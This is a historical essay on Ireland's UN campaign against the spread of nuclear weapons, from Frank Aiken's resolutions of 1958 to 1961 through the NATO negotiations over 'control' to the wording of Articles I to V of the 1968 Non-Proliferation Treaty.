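The UN General Assembly's *841st Plenary Meeting* (1959) records that, before that vote, Aiken conceded that a resolution could do little more than improve the climate for agreement among the major powers. But he thought a large majority would assure those powers that the other states would sign a promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons if the major powers first agreed not to transfer them. Responsibility would then, in his view, lie clearly with the major powers. Several governments, however, had supported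 the draft because it was procedural, so their votes could not show whether they would sign such a promise.

Aiken made a second proposal that year. Neighbouring states would form "areas of law" and pledge to observe the UN Charter, and in exchange the big nuclear states would guarantee their security. Unlike the exchange of promises, this would have given some protection to a country that renounced the bomb when its rival did not. Noel Dorr, a junior member of the Irish delegation in 1961, describes the proposal in *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* (2010) and recalls that it met with little success.

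### The vote of 1960

The ten-nation committee met in Geneva in 1960 but had barely discussed the Irish suggestion when the Eastern delegations walked out in June. Ireland again asked for a place on the Assembly's agenda in a letter dated 15 August, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among that session's documents. This time Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco joined Ireland as sponsors.

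Aiken told the First Committee that the danger had grown considerably in two years. He said scientists agreed that it was feasible to check whether a country was making nuclear weapons. But as the weapons became cheaper, governments would find it harder to resist pressure from their own military staffs, and every new nuclear state would strengthen the case generals made in other countries. Indonesia's delegate quoted a warning from the American senator Albert Gore that new production processes would soon bring the bomb within reach of twenty or more nations. One of the processes under discussion was a Dutch centrifuge for enriching uranium, and the Netherlands felt obliged to promise that it would use the machine only for peaceful purposes.

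Boland was president of the Assembly that year and took the chair for the final vote. The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959) and its counterpart for the following year, the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960), give the recorded votes:

| | 20 November 1959 | 20 December 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 68 | 68 |
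| Against | 0 | 0 |
| Abstaining | 12 | 26 |
| Not voting | 2 | 5 |
| United States | Yes | Abstained |
| Soviet Union | Abstained | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Abstained |
| France | Abstained | Abstained |

The totals were the same in both years, but many of the supporters were different. Twenty-two states that had voted yes in 1959 abstained in 1960: nine NATO members, nine Latin American countries, and Australia, the Philippines, Spain and South Africa. Their replacements were the nine members of the Soviet bloc, twelve of the seventeen countries that had joined the UN that year, and Morocco, which had missed the 1959 vote. If the UN had admitted no new members in 1960, support would have fallen to 56.

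The move from a study in 1959 to a call for immediate restraint in 1960 helps explain why East and West changed places. The treatment of control does not, because it was almost the same in both resolutions. The 1960 resolution still allowed states to station weapons abroad, and Bulgaria voted for it despite having attacked that gap in 1959. By 1960 NATO was considering a nuclear force of its own, and Bulgaria's delegate warned that West Germany might obtain nuclear weapons under cover of the alliance. A call not to relinquish control of nuclear weapons could embarrass NATO over that plan in a way that a study could not. The Soviet bloc also no longer had to endorse the inspection of non-nuclear states as part of the immediate measures.

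The same changes drove away some Western supporters. The Dutch delegate, Schurmann, still considered any increase in the number of nuclear powers a great danger, but he regretted that Ireland had dropped the study. Governments would take on a moral obligation with no time limit and no adequate check on compliance, and he thought a state willing to evade it could gain a military advantage. Peru's delegate objected on legal grounds that the draft guaranteed the obligation it imposed only by a presumption of good faith, which he thought untenable given how deeply states distrusted one another.

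India voted yes but had the opposite worry. Its delegate, Krishna Menon, told the plenary that one paragraph of the preamble could be read as allowing the nuclear powers to go on making and keeping their weapons. He also insisted that the word "temporary" did not permit anyone to depart from the resolution before a permanent agreement was in place. He said India had supported the text because it was "the best we could obtain", according to the UN General Assembly's *960th Plenary Meeting* (1960).

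By then France had tested its bomb and was planning a nuclear striking force. Moch's objection to a monopoly applied even more strongly to a text that called for immediate action, although France was now among the states that would keep their weapons.

### How Washington lined up its allies

By early November the United States had firmly decided to abstain, but several allies were planning to vote yes. The US State Department (1960) therefore instructed its mission in Paris by telegram to raise the matter in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, on 9 November, the day after the American presidential election. The department described itself as "disturbed" that Britain and some others had not fully appreciated how the Irish resolution might restrict NATO.

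Britain was relying on the word "control". The State Department conceded that a ban on relinquishing control did not strictly conflict with future sharing arrangements in NATO. But it considered the distinction "artificial" and did not think this would justify a later claim that the resolution allowed a larger stockpile in Europe or other steps to strengthen the alliance's deterrent.

The resolution's wording supported the British argument, since it did not mention stockpiles. The Americans had a more political concern, that a government voting for the resolution would take on an implied moral commitment with no time limit, even though the resolution was only a recommendation. Critics could then accuse that government of bad faith whenever NATO's arrangements changed.

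In the telegram, the department also put less weight on verification than it had before the 1959 session, when it called verification perhaps the most important reason for rejecting the Irish proposal. In November 1960 it mentioned that nobody could check compliance, but added that "this is not major point". Its main concern was to keep the United States and its allies free to take whatever steps they might think necessary for their defence. It also feared that a precedent for unverified declarations would weaken the Western position in other disarmament negotiations, and thought that if the spread of nuclear weapons worried Moscow, the West should use that worry to press for a halt to the production of nuclear material.

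The department's instructions were to urge the allies to abstain, or at least to keep their public statements consistent, and to back an American statement defending nuclear deterrence as part of collective security. The United States planned to say that it opposed the spread of independent national nuclear forces and that its own law forbade handing weapons over. Although it would not support the resolution, its public position was close to the resolution's aim.

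The effort largely succeeded. Ten of the fourteen NATO members in the UN abstained, including Britain. Britain probably changed its vote more because of the alliance than because it read the resolution differently, since on 1 December Ormsby-Gore was still describing the Irish draft as one of the three least contentious texts before the committee. Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway voted yes. Denmark and Norway had refused to accept nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime, and were already doing most of what the resolution called for.

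### Criticism in Dublin

Aiken also had to defend the campaign at home. Seán Lemass had been taoiseach for two weeks when the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, debated foreign affairs on 7 July 1959. Speakers from the opposition party Fine Gael had attacked Aiken repeatedly since 1957, arguing that "a tiny country" should leave world affairs to the great powers and that he was making enemies among Ireland's friends, above all in the United States.

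Taoisigh did not usually intervene in such debates, but Lemass did, ending speculation that he was less committed to Aiken than de Valera had been. He told the house that Ireland had a significant contribution to make to peace and international order. His speech did not answer the charge about American displeasure, but the United States' support for the resolution in that November's vote did so for a time. A year later, the critics could have pointed out that Ireland was on the same side as the Soviet Union and that the United States was lobbying its allies against the Irish text.

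The more searching criticism came from within the government. Seán MacEntee, a veteran of Aiken's party who was minister for health and *tánaiste* (deputy prime minister), submitted a statement entitled "Nuclear Weapons: Proposed Declaration" on 5 January 1961. Sixteen days earlier, the Assembly had called on non-nuclear states to refrain from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The statement's title suggests that the cabinet was considering a declaration by Ireland itself. According to O'Driscoll's summary for the Wilson Center, MacEntee's critique concerned sovereignty, inequality, power politics and implementation, and anticipated later criticism of the NPT.

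Ireland had a good answer on sovereignty. Aiken had admitted to the First Committee in December that his plan would restrict what states could do, but he preferred reasonable restrictions to what others had called "uncontrollable anarchy". The measures in resolution 1576 were also voluntary. But this weakened the case on enforcement, because states cannot safely rely on the restraint of a neighbour that can leave whenever it likes. The Netherlands and Peru abstained for a similar reason.

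Aiken thought inspectors could tell whether a country was manufacturing nuclear weapons, but he had conceded in 1958 that they probably could not detect a secret transfer. Inspection on these terms would fall more heavily on countries without nuclear weapons than on those that already had them, adding to the inequality between them.

The best available reply on inequality was that refusing to sign would not reduce it. Ireland would have no nuclear weapons in either case, and if others acquired them, more states would be able to threaten it. Indonesia's delegate had suggested a more ambitious answer in December. He argued that stopping the spread ultimately depended on the states without nuclear weapons, since they could refuse to make or accept them, and he proposed that a committee of those states draft the agreement. That would have given them some say over the terms, but they could not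 have made the nuclear powers accept the result. The resolution also did not require those powers to give up any weapons.

Aiken could answer the objection about power politics by saying that he was not relying on goodwill, since he had told the Assembly in 1959 that settling the problem without delay was clearly in the major powers' own interest. But the American telegram of November 1960 supports MacEntee. The United States agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was against its interest, but gave priority to its freedom to reorganise NATO's defences. Aiken needed Washington to change that priority, which neither a better text nor a larger majority had yet achieved. He overcame MacEntee's opposition in the cabinet and took the proposal to the incoming Kennedy administration.

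## The unanimous resolution of 1961

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, and on 14 March Aiken's department sent all its missions a confidential memorandum, "Arms Control", commenting on an article Kennedy had published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the previous November. According to the summary in the Digital Archive's *Ireland*, a collection of diplomatic documents, Kennedy encouraged Aiken to redouble his efforts but did not win his full confidence. Aiken saw that American arms control plans did not necessarily match Ireland's hopes for disarmament. He thought vested interests could delay general disarmament for generations and that the public had to understand this, so he intended to keep taking small steps.

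His caution was justified, since the Irish resolution was a minor matter to the new administration. In October, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* (Rusk, 1961) listed it among the "minor resolutions" that would come up alongside the main contest over nuclear tests. But American policy had changed. On 25 September the United States had issued a disarmament plan with wording on the spread of nuclear weapons very close to that of the 1960 Irish resolution. Both this plan and a Soviet declaration allowed for steps against the spread of nuclear weapons before any agreement on general disarmament. The United States had insisted since 1958 that the two issues could not be separated, and it would now have found it awkward to abstain on a principle in its own plan.

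The administration also changed its mind about the word "control". In November 1960 the State Department had called the distinction between relinquishing control of nuclear weapons and other forms of sharing "artificial". Eleven months later American diplomats were using that distinction to persuade their allies to support Ireland.

### The first draft

Seán Ronan, who headed the political and information divisions of Aiken's department, handled much of the negotiation in New York. His confidential report to Dublin, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), is the fullest inside account of the talks. American telegrams fill in several details he left out.

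Ireland gave its preliminary draft to the American embassy on 18 August. The operative part reaffirmed the 1960 resolution and called on the four nuclear powers to use their "best endeavours" to conclude an international agreement. Under it, these powers would promise not to give nuclear weapons to other states. The other states would promise not to accept or make them, and would help with inspection. Ronan also had copies passed to the British, French, Canadian, Japanese, Polish and Soviet governments.

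Ireland knew little about the Soviet position at this stage. Aiken had told the American ambassador that Ireland had sounded out the Soviet Union, but when an embassy officer asked Ronan for details, he knew of no recent approach and suggested that Aiken had been "somewhat carried away by his own concern" (Stockdale, 1961, *Irish Item on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons*).

Britain thought the draft much more dangerous than the resolution of 1960. A State Department cable, Bowles (1961), reports Britain's two main objections. A promise "not to give" nuclear weapons seemed incompatible with NATO's existing arrangements, and naming four nuclear powers might cause trouble with France. Britain wanted to return to the language about relinquishing control, but would not promise its vote even if Ireland agreed. The State Department did not object to the reference to four powers,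 and was ready to support the draft if Ireland changed "give" to "relinquish control over" and Britain and France supported it too.

### The argument inside NATO

The change from "give" to "relinquish control" protected the United States but not the allies that hosted its weapons. They would still be promising not to "accept" nuclear weapons when American bombs were already on their territory. At a North Atlantic Council meeting on 11 October, the Belgian representative, André de Staercke, argued that the draft would commit these countries as much as it committed the United States. According to a State Department telegram, the American representative answered that the wording applied to national forces, not to a multinational one. This answer did not satisfy Belgium, the Netherlands or Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general.

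On 25 October the Americans proposed that the Council privately record its interpretation that the resolution was consistent with NATO's stockpiles and with any future multilateral force. Each government could then vote for the resolution. Most of the allies refused, including every non-nuclear member whose forces could deliver nuclear weapons. The Dutch representative reminded the Americans that they had warned against implied moral commitments in 1960. He said a government might get out of such a commitment to its own satisfaction but not to that of others. Stikker called accepting the ambiguity the "worst of all policies", according to another State Department telegram.

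Britain proposed inserting "control of" after "accept", to distinguish the stationing of weapons from what its representative called the "button pressing procedure". Stikker had suggested "full national control", which would have permitted more, but Britain expected Ireland and unfriendly governments to resist it. With the British amendment, every ally except France and Portugal appeared ready to vote for the resolution. The discussion still disturbed the American representative, Thomas Finletter, so much that he asked for the secretary of state's personal attention before Washington approved the unamended text.

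The American mission in New York worried about the opposite risk. If the United States publicly explained how it read the resolution, opponents could accuse it of misleading the world about its own disarmament plan, and all of NATO's sharing arrangements might come up for debate. The mission therefore hoped to avoid a statement. A State Department copy of the mission's telegram also contains a Canadian redraft that put the promises of nuclear and non-nuclear states into the same agreement, as the final resolution does. Canada wanted to avoid the impression that states could act unilaterally, outside an international agreement.

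### "Possession" and inspection

Ireland nearly reopened the argument in November. On the 13th Ronan told an American delegate, "rather hesitantly", that the word "control" had been changed to "possession" in the promise not to accept control of nuclear weapons. He added that inspection would now apply only to non-nuclear states. The nuclear powers could not agree on how to inspect one another, and Ireland feared that including them would prevent any action. Stevenson (1961), the telegram reporting this conversation, also records an immediate American warning about "possession".

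Washington replied that the word "possession" might rule out placing American nuclear weapons on allied territory. The State Department called control the broader idea and the real key to the problem Ireland was trying to solve. It also wanted a vaguer reference to inspection, because a rule covering only non-nuclear states would prejudge later negotiations.

Ireland circulated its draft in the First Committee on 17 November and the final text on 29 November. The table compares the final text with the August draft.

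| Point | August draft | Final text | Pressure for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States called on to seek an agreement | The four nuclear powers | All states, and the nuclear powers in particular | Britain objected to naming four powers |
| Promise of the nuclear powers | Not to give nuclear weapons to other states | Not to relinquish control of them to other states, or transmit the information needed to make them | Britain and the United States wanted "control"; Ireland restored the information clause from 1960 |
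| Promise of the other states | Not to accept or make nuclear weapons | Not to manufacture them or otherwise acquire control of them | NATO allies objected to "accept", and the United States to "possession" |
| Inspection | In the operative part | In the preamble | Ireland moved it in deference to the Soviet Union |
| The 1960 resolution | A paragraph reaffirming it | A mention in the preamble | Aiken agreed to drop the paragraph as a repetition |

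Mervyn O'Driscoll, in his note on Ronan's report, says that Ireland wrote the text largely to avoid the issue of nuclear sharing. That is true of the final version, but the American telegrams show that Ireland twice proposed wording that might have restricted sharing, first with "give" and "accept" and then with "possession", and backed down each time to keep NATO members' votes.

Ireland also considered referring the question to a new disarmament committee or to the existing UN Disarmament Commission. The United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating over who would sit on the new committee, so nobody could be sure when it would meet. The ten-nation committee had failed the year before. Ronan consulted other delegations and left out the referral clause. Aiken instead suggested in his speech that a few experts from the nuclear powers draft the agreement. Those powers would sign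 it first, and the UN would then approve it and open it to all other states. The plan was practical, but it gave non-nuclear states little say over terms that would bind them.

### The Swedish draft

Sweden and seven other countries, among them Austria, Ethiopia and Tunisia, offered a different approach. Their draft asked the UN secretary-general to find out under what conditions non-nuclear states might promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and under what conditions they might refuse to host another country's. Ireland voted for the draft but declined an invitation to co-sponsor it, because it did not feel able to ask non-nuclear states to turn away nuclear-armed allies whose help they wanted.

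Many delegations disliked the Swedish draft for the same reason. The United States argued that defensive arrangements could not end until the conditions that made them necessary had disappeared. The First Committee approved the draft by 57 votes to 12, with 32 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 4 December as resolution 1664, by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions.

The committee vote is the best available evidence of how an Irish text that touched on nuclear sharing would have fared. The ten NATO members that had abstained on the Irish resolution in 1960 voted against the Swedish draft. Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway supported it, as they had supported Ireland. The Swedish draft only set up an inquiry, while Ireland was calling for a treaty. The ten governments were evidently less worried by a strong resolution than by one that mentioned foreign weapons on their territory.

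The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *The prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1961) shows Ireland as the draft's only sponsor, although four countries had joined it the year before. Ronan does not explain the change. Sponsoring the draft alone let Ireland change the wording after talking to the Americans or the Soviets without first getting Ghana or Japan to agree. It also kept the text from looking like the work of any group of states.

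### Adoption without a vote

The debate was short and mostly friendly. Peru, which had objected in 1960 to relying on good faith, welcomed the move from a voluntary declaration to an international agreement. Britain said the resolution would put the nuclear powers under a greater obligation to agree on general disarmament. Italy, which had opposed the Swedish draft, preferred the Irish approach.

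The old quarrel still came up. Ukraine's foreign minister, speaking for the Soviet bloc, supported the draft but complained that it did not cover moving nuclear weapons to other countries. He saw no difference between moving the weapons and relinquishing control of them, and he denounced West Germany for training its forces to use nuclear weapons. The American delegate replied that NATO's stockpiles were only for deterrence. Poland warned that arming West Germany could set off a chain reaction. Iraq accused Israel of building a reactor, with French help, that could be used to make nuclear weapons, and Israel answered that its research was peaceful.

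India made what Ronan called the most critical and "perhaps condescending" statement. Its delegate said that India had raised the problem in 1956. He had heard that an agreement could come only as part of general disarmament. If so, he said, the resolution would have very little effect, and some states might build the bomb during the long wait. He also wanted the text to say "transfer of control" instead of "relinquishing control". He added that India's vote would not mean accepting that the existing nuclear powers could go on making nuclear weapons.

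France remained the obstacle. It had told its allies in October that it would abstain whatever the wording, because it would accept limits on dissemination only within a disarmament agreement. Its delegation in New York told Ronan that it admired the Irish initiative but could not support the draft. Ireland suggested that adoption by acclamation might make the French position easier, since the chairman declares a text adopted if nobody objects and no delegation has to vote or abstain. The French agreed with some reluctance, but said they would have to abstain if there was a vote.

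Víctor Andrés Belaúnde of Peru, a former president of the Assembly, agreed to propose that the committee approve the draft unanimously without a vote. Nobody objected, and the chairman declared it adopted. The Assembly did the same on Monday 4 December. Aiken avoided a vote so that one government would not have to state its position, although in 1958 he had demanded a roll call to make governments state theirs.

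The arrangement depended on every delegation's restraint, since any of them could have asked for a vote. Aiken was careful not to disturb it. When El Salvador proposed adding the words "or acquiring them" to the preamble to match the operative part, he said he would have liked to accept the change, but he had already shown the text to several delegations and thought it better to leave it alone.

The resolution was unanimous only in the sense that no government opposed it. The Irish Independent writes that the United States and the Soviet Union both "voted in favour", but neither cast a vote. Both did speak in support, after taking opposite sides in 1959 and 1960. French consent meant much less, because France let the resolution through without accepting its approach.

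### What Moscow gained

Ronan does not report the Soviet government's reasons, but the text and the debate suggest some. The Soviet Union had abstained in 1959 because the Irish draft did nothing about American weapons in Europe. The 1961 resolution did nothing about them either, but it called for a treaty that would bar West Germany from manufacturing nuclear weapons or acquiring control of them. The United States had publicly supported that aim, and Soviet diplomats could quote the resolution if NATO moved towards giving West German forces more authority over nuclear weapons.

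Moscow also got inspection removed from the operative part, and the resolution put no limit on the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union had broken off nuclear assistance to China in 1959, so it gave up less by accepting a ban on transfers than it would have in 1958.

### The text of resolution 1665

The United Nations' *Resolutions adopted by the General Assembly during its Sixteenth Session* (1962) gives the resolution's full text. The preamble recalls the two earlier resolutions and describes an increase in the number of nuclear states as "growing more imminent". It also states the belief that an international agreement "subject to inspection and control" is needed. The first of the two operative paragraphs contains nearly all the substance.

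Resolution 1665 calls on all states, and the nuclear powers in particular, to use their "best endeavours" to secure an agreement. This call sets no deadline, names no forum, and does not require restraint in the meantime. The 1960 resolution did call for restraint, but resolution 1665 only recalls that text without reaffirming it. Ronan considered the new resolution much stronger because it called for a binding agreement. But a government could support it without accepting any immediate limit on its own actions, which suited those that had abstained in 1960.

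Under the agreement, the nuclear states would not relinquish control of nuclear weapons to states without them, or give those states the information needed to manufacture the weapons. The text has the same gaps as the 1960 resolution, since it does not define control or specify whether a jointly owned NATO force would count as a recipient. It also leaves open whether a country that tested a bomb after 1961 but before the treaty would count as a nuclear state.

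Under the resolution, the non-nuclear states would promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons "or otherwise acquire control" of them. They could still have American weapons on their territory, and perhaps even on their aircraft. The resolution does not specify how close a country may come to a bomb before it is "manufacturing" one, and the exchange between Iraq and Israel showed that this was already a practical question. The promise also does not stop one non-nuclear state from helping another, because the ban on passing on information applies only to nuclear states.

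The resolution's second paragraph urges every state "to co-operate to those ends". The wording is broad enough to include governments outside the UN, such as Beijing and Bonn, but does not define cooperation.

Later descriptions sometimes overstate what the resolution asked for. The overview in Security Council Report's *A/RES/1665 (XVI)* (1961) describes it as calling for comprehensive safeguards and for work towards eliminating nuclear weapons. The resolution's text mentions inspection only in general terms and does not ask any nuclear state to give up a weapon.

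### Was the ambiguity an achievement?

The case for leaving the question of nuclear sharing open rests on the negotiations of October and November. Most NATO governments refused to support the draft while it said "accept" but were ready to support it once it said "accept control of". Ten NATO members voted against the Swedish draft, which openly raised the stationing of weapons. An Irish resolution that settled the question in Moscow's favour would probably have met the same opposition, and the Soviet bloc would have found it very hard to support one that expressly permitted nuclear sharing. By leaving the question open, Ireland got both sides to endorse the outline of a treaty. Ireland maintained until 1968 that the resolution had set the basic framework for negotiations, according to O'Driscoll's essay for the Wilson Center.

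The argument against the resolution is that Ireland left out the main dispute. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a lecture on the origins of the NPT, argues that experts of the time worried mostly about American transfers of nuclear weapons to West Germany and other NATO members. On that subject, the two sides accepted the word "control" but interpreted it differently. American diplomats had told their allies that the resolution was compatible with a multilateral force, while the Soviet bloc said during the debate that stationing weapons abroad was no different from giving up control of them. Negotiators of any treaty that used the same language would have to settle which reading was right.

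The second reading is right about what remained unsettled, but that does not mean Ireland had a better option. Neither side was ready to concede the point in 1961, and the Irish text did not deceive them, since NATO had discussed the gap for weeks and the Soviet bloc had complained about it since 1959. Stikker's objection still applies to the public, which was not told of the interpretation the United States had offered its allies. The delay also carried the risk India had identified, because the resolution did nothing to stop another country from building a bomb before the powers agreed on a treaty.

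## How much of the 1968 treaty came from Ireland

Irish officials credit Aiken with starting the NPT. In a parliamentary debate published by the Oireachtas (1995), a speaker praised him for "initiating the treaty" and for being the first to raise nonproliferation at the United Nations, in 1958. *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, presents the treaty as the culmination of the Irish initiative and says Aiken was invited to sign it first in honour of Ireland's role. The claim that he was the first to raise the issue, in 1958, is wrong as stated, but the credit for starting the treaty is partly deserved. How much he deserves depends on why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it.

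### Proposals before September 1958

In 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were negotiating in London in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. On 16 April the Soviet delegate, Zorin, complained to the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, about bases near the Soviet border where other countries used American-supplied weapons. Stassen answered that his government had delivered no nuclear weapons to other states and that American law forbade it, according to the US embassy's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1957).

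Four days later in Washington, Stassen told Dulles that Moscow feared "irresponsible" powers might acquire nuclear weapons and draw it into a conflict with the United States. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957) records Dulles's reply that this was "important common ground". Dulles thought that progress on what officials called the "fourth country" problem would justify some risk even without a substantial disarmament agreement.

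By June the Americans had drafted both halves of the exchange of promises in a top-secret outline of their negotiating position, the U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Position Paper*. All parties except the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would agree not to manufacture nuclear weapons. Every party would agree not to transfer such weapons "out of its control" or accept them from others. The paper made an exception for self-defence against an armed attack and expressly allowed nuclear powers to station weapons with allies and train allied forces to use them.

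The Western powers tabled a joint plan for partial disarmament on 29 August 1957, as a British minister told the House of Commons in Hansard (1958). Henry Sokolski, a specialist in nonproliferation policy, writes in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us* that the transfer clause in the plan the Americans submitted let the United States hand control of weapons to NATO allies if they needed them to repel an attack. American officials deleted the promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons, but the plan would have stopped all parties from producing nuclear material for weapons, which would have kept most newcomers from building a bomb.

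There were other precedents. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory, and in 1956 and 1957 the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons from central Europe. So Aiken was not the first to raise the spread of nuclear weapons, even within the UN, and he did not invent the two-sided promise. It is unclear whether he drew on the Western plan.

The American paper treated its provisions as "inseparable parts of a whole", so the clause on transfers would have taken effect only together with a test suspension, cuts in armed forces and a large inspection system. The Soviet Union rejected the Western package. Aiken took the clause on transfers, on which the two sides had most in common, and proposed it on its own. He also left out the exception for self-defence, which covered exactly the case NATO was preparing for.

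In April 1957 Dulles said he hoped the easier problems would not be tied to harder ones, because that could prevent any of them from being solved. Eighteen months later, after Sputnik and NATO's decision to store American warheads in Europe, his department rejected the Irish proposal, partly because it separated the spread of nuclear weapons from general disarmament.

### From resolution 1665 to an agreed text

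The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1961 on a new negotiating body, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC). It met in Geneva from March 1962 with the two superpowers as co-chairs. Five members belonged to NATO, five to the Warsaw Pact and eight to neither, including India, Mexico and Sweden. Ireland was not a member, and France did not take its seat.

The committee made no real progress on a nonproliferation treaty in 1962 or 1963, according to the Irish cabinet memorandum *Extract from Memo. for Govt. dated 13/11/1964* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964). Aiken welcomed the August 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but warned the Assembly that it was not an insurmountable barrier to new nuclear states.

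In 1964 the committee took resolution 1665 as its starting point, and the dispute centred on the gap in its wording. The United States and Britain argued that they could set up the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with mixed crews, to comply with the Irish text. They said a treaty repeating that text would bind the fleet and so was Moscow's best safeguard. The Soviet Union replied that a treaty and the fleet were incompatible. Poland and Romania wanted an official interpretation of the Irish resolution to settle the matter. Aiken's department suspected that Moscow was less interested in defining dissemination than in getting NATO to drop the fleet.

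China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. India had warned in 1961 that this might happen, and it now had a nuclear-armed neighbour that it had fought in a border war two years earlier. In 1967 an Indian minister complained that his country had shown restraint and would end up worse off than China, which had not. The test also showed a limit of the Irish approach. China was outside the UN and had promised nothing, and a ban on transfers could not have stopped it because it had finished the work without Soviet help.

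The Irish text was still useful to Western governments. During the British election campaign that autumn, the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, announced that Britain and the United States had outlined a treaty based on the Irish resolution, and the State Department confirmed it. The United States submitted a full draft to the Geneva committee on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own to the Assembly on 24 September. The American draft allowed a jointly owned fleet as long as it did not add to the number of independent nuclear powers. The Soviet draft forbade giving non-nuclear states any share in nuclear weapons, even through an alliance.

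The Assembly then set terms for both in Resolution 2028 (XX) of 19 November 1965, which the eight unaligned members of the committee had drafted. It passed by 93 votes to none, with 5 abstentions. Under its five principles, the treaty should contain no loopholes that would let anyone spread nuclear weapons directly or indirectly, and it should strike "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. It should also be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions to make it effective, and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons altogether. These principles required the Irish exchange of promises to be fair and to take the nuclear powers' own arsenals into account.

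Sokolski dates the serious American effort to when it became clear that the NATO allies were not keen on the Multilateral Force. Once Washington had given up the fleet, Moscow accepted language that allowed American weapons to stay in Europe under American control. The superpowers settled the core wording by the end of 1966 and tabled identical drafts on 24 August 1967, leaving the article on inspection blank until the following January.

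The Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and those abstaining included Brazil, France, India and Spain, according to *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), an American law journal article.

### The wording compared

Article I of the NPT sets out the nuclear states' promise, and Article II sets out the non-nuclear states' promise. Resolution 1665 lists the two promises in the same order.

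| Point | Resolution 1665 (1961) | NPT, Articles I and II (1968) |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a nuclear state | No definition | A state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (defined in Article IX) |
| What nuclear states may not hand over | Control of nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, "other nuclear explosive devices", or control over either, "directly, or indirectly" |
| To whom | States without nuclear weapons | "Any recipient whatsoever" |
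| Help with building a bomb | Not to transmit the information needed for manufacture | Not "in any way" to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear state to make or acquire one |
| What non-nuclear states may not do | Manufacture nuclear weapons "or otherwise acquire control" of them | Receive weapons, devices or control over them from anyone; manufacture "or otherwise acquire" weapons or devices |
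| Seeking help | No provision | Not to "seek or receive any assistance" in manufacture |

Ireland's 1961 resolution and the 1968 treaty pair the same two promises, and both use the phrase "manufacture or otherwise acquire". The treaty changed the main verb from "relinquish" to "transfer". India had asked Ireland to use "transfer of control" in 1961, but the American paper of 1957 had also used "transfer", so the word cannot be credited to either country alone.

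The treaty closes several gaps that Ireland had left. Its ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" covers alliances as well as states. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that the treaty barred the transfer of nuclear weapons or their ownership to a multilateral body, which ruled out the fleet that American diplomats had told their allies the Irish text would permit. The treaty also stops the United States from giving Britain finished warheads, though not from helping Britain design its own. It forbids non-nuclear states to accept another state's help in making a bomb, whereas resolution 1665 restricted the supply of information only by nuclear states.

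The treaty restricted American weapons in Europe less than its wording suggests. Resolution 1665 forbade handing over control of nuclear weapons, while Article I of the treaty forbids handing over the weapons or control of them. Article I therefore seems to cover physical possession, which Washington had refused to let Ireland mention in November 1961. But Rusk testified that stationing weapons on allied territory transferred neither the weapons nor control of them "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would no longer apply.

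Sokolski cites a congressional investigation that found German aircraft fuelled, ready for take-off and loaded with American nuclear weapons. Under Article I the United States had to maintain both that it kept control of these weapons and that attaching them to an ally's aircraft did not transfer them, so the negotiators had moved the ambiguity from the word "control" to the word "transfer".

The treaty's preamble also refers to its source, placing the treaty "in conformity with" Assembly resolutions calling for an agreement on the prevention of "wider dissemination of nuclear weapons". This was the title of Ireland's agenda item, and by 1968 most diplomats were saying "non-proliferation" instead. The exchange of promises that Ireland got the Assembly to endorse is recognisably the core of Articles I and II, but the treaty has nine other articles.

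### What others added

Ireland can claim some credit for the principle behind the safeguards in Article III. In his speech of September 1958, Aiken proposed UN supervision of the civilian nuclear programmes of non-nuclear states, and the treaty requires inspections only in those states. But he did not design the system, and the safeguards work went to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had grown out of Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology under inspection.

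Article III requires safeguards on all nuclear material in a non-nuclear party's peaceful activities. It also bars every party from exporting such material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards.

West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The German foreign minister suggested in 1967 that checking the end products would be enough, possibly with automatic instruments. The final text requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic development. It also lets states negotiate with the IAEA as a group, which allowed Western Europe to keep its own inspectorate, Euratom. The United States and Britain, but not the Soviet Union, volunteered to open their civilian facilities to inspection.

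The Irish resolutions offered non-nuclear states no technology in return for their promise. Article IV of the 1968 treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. Article V promises access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions carried out by others. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions for canals and mining. Brazil wanted the right to develop the explosives itself. Nigeria, which had no nuclear programme, wanted its scientists to be able to work in every field, including this one. The treaty allowed neither, because nobody could tell a peaceful explosive from a bomb.

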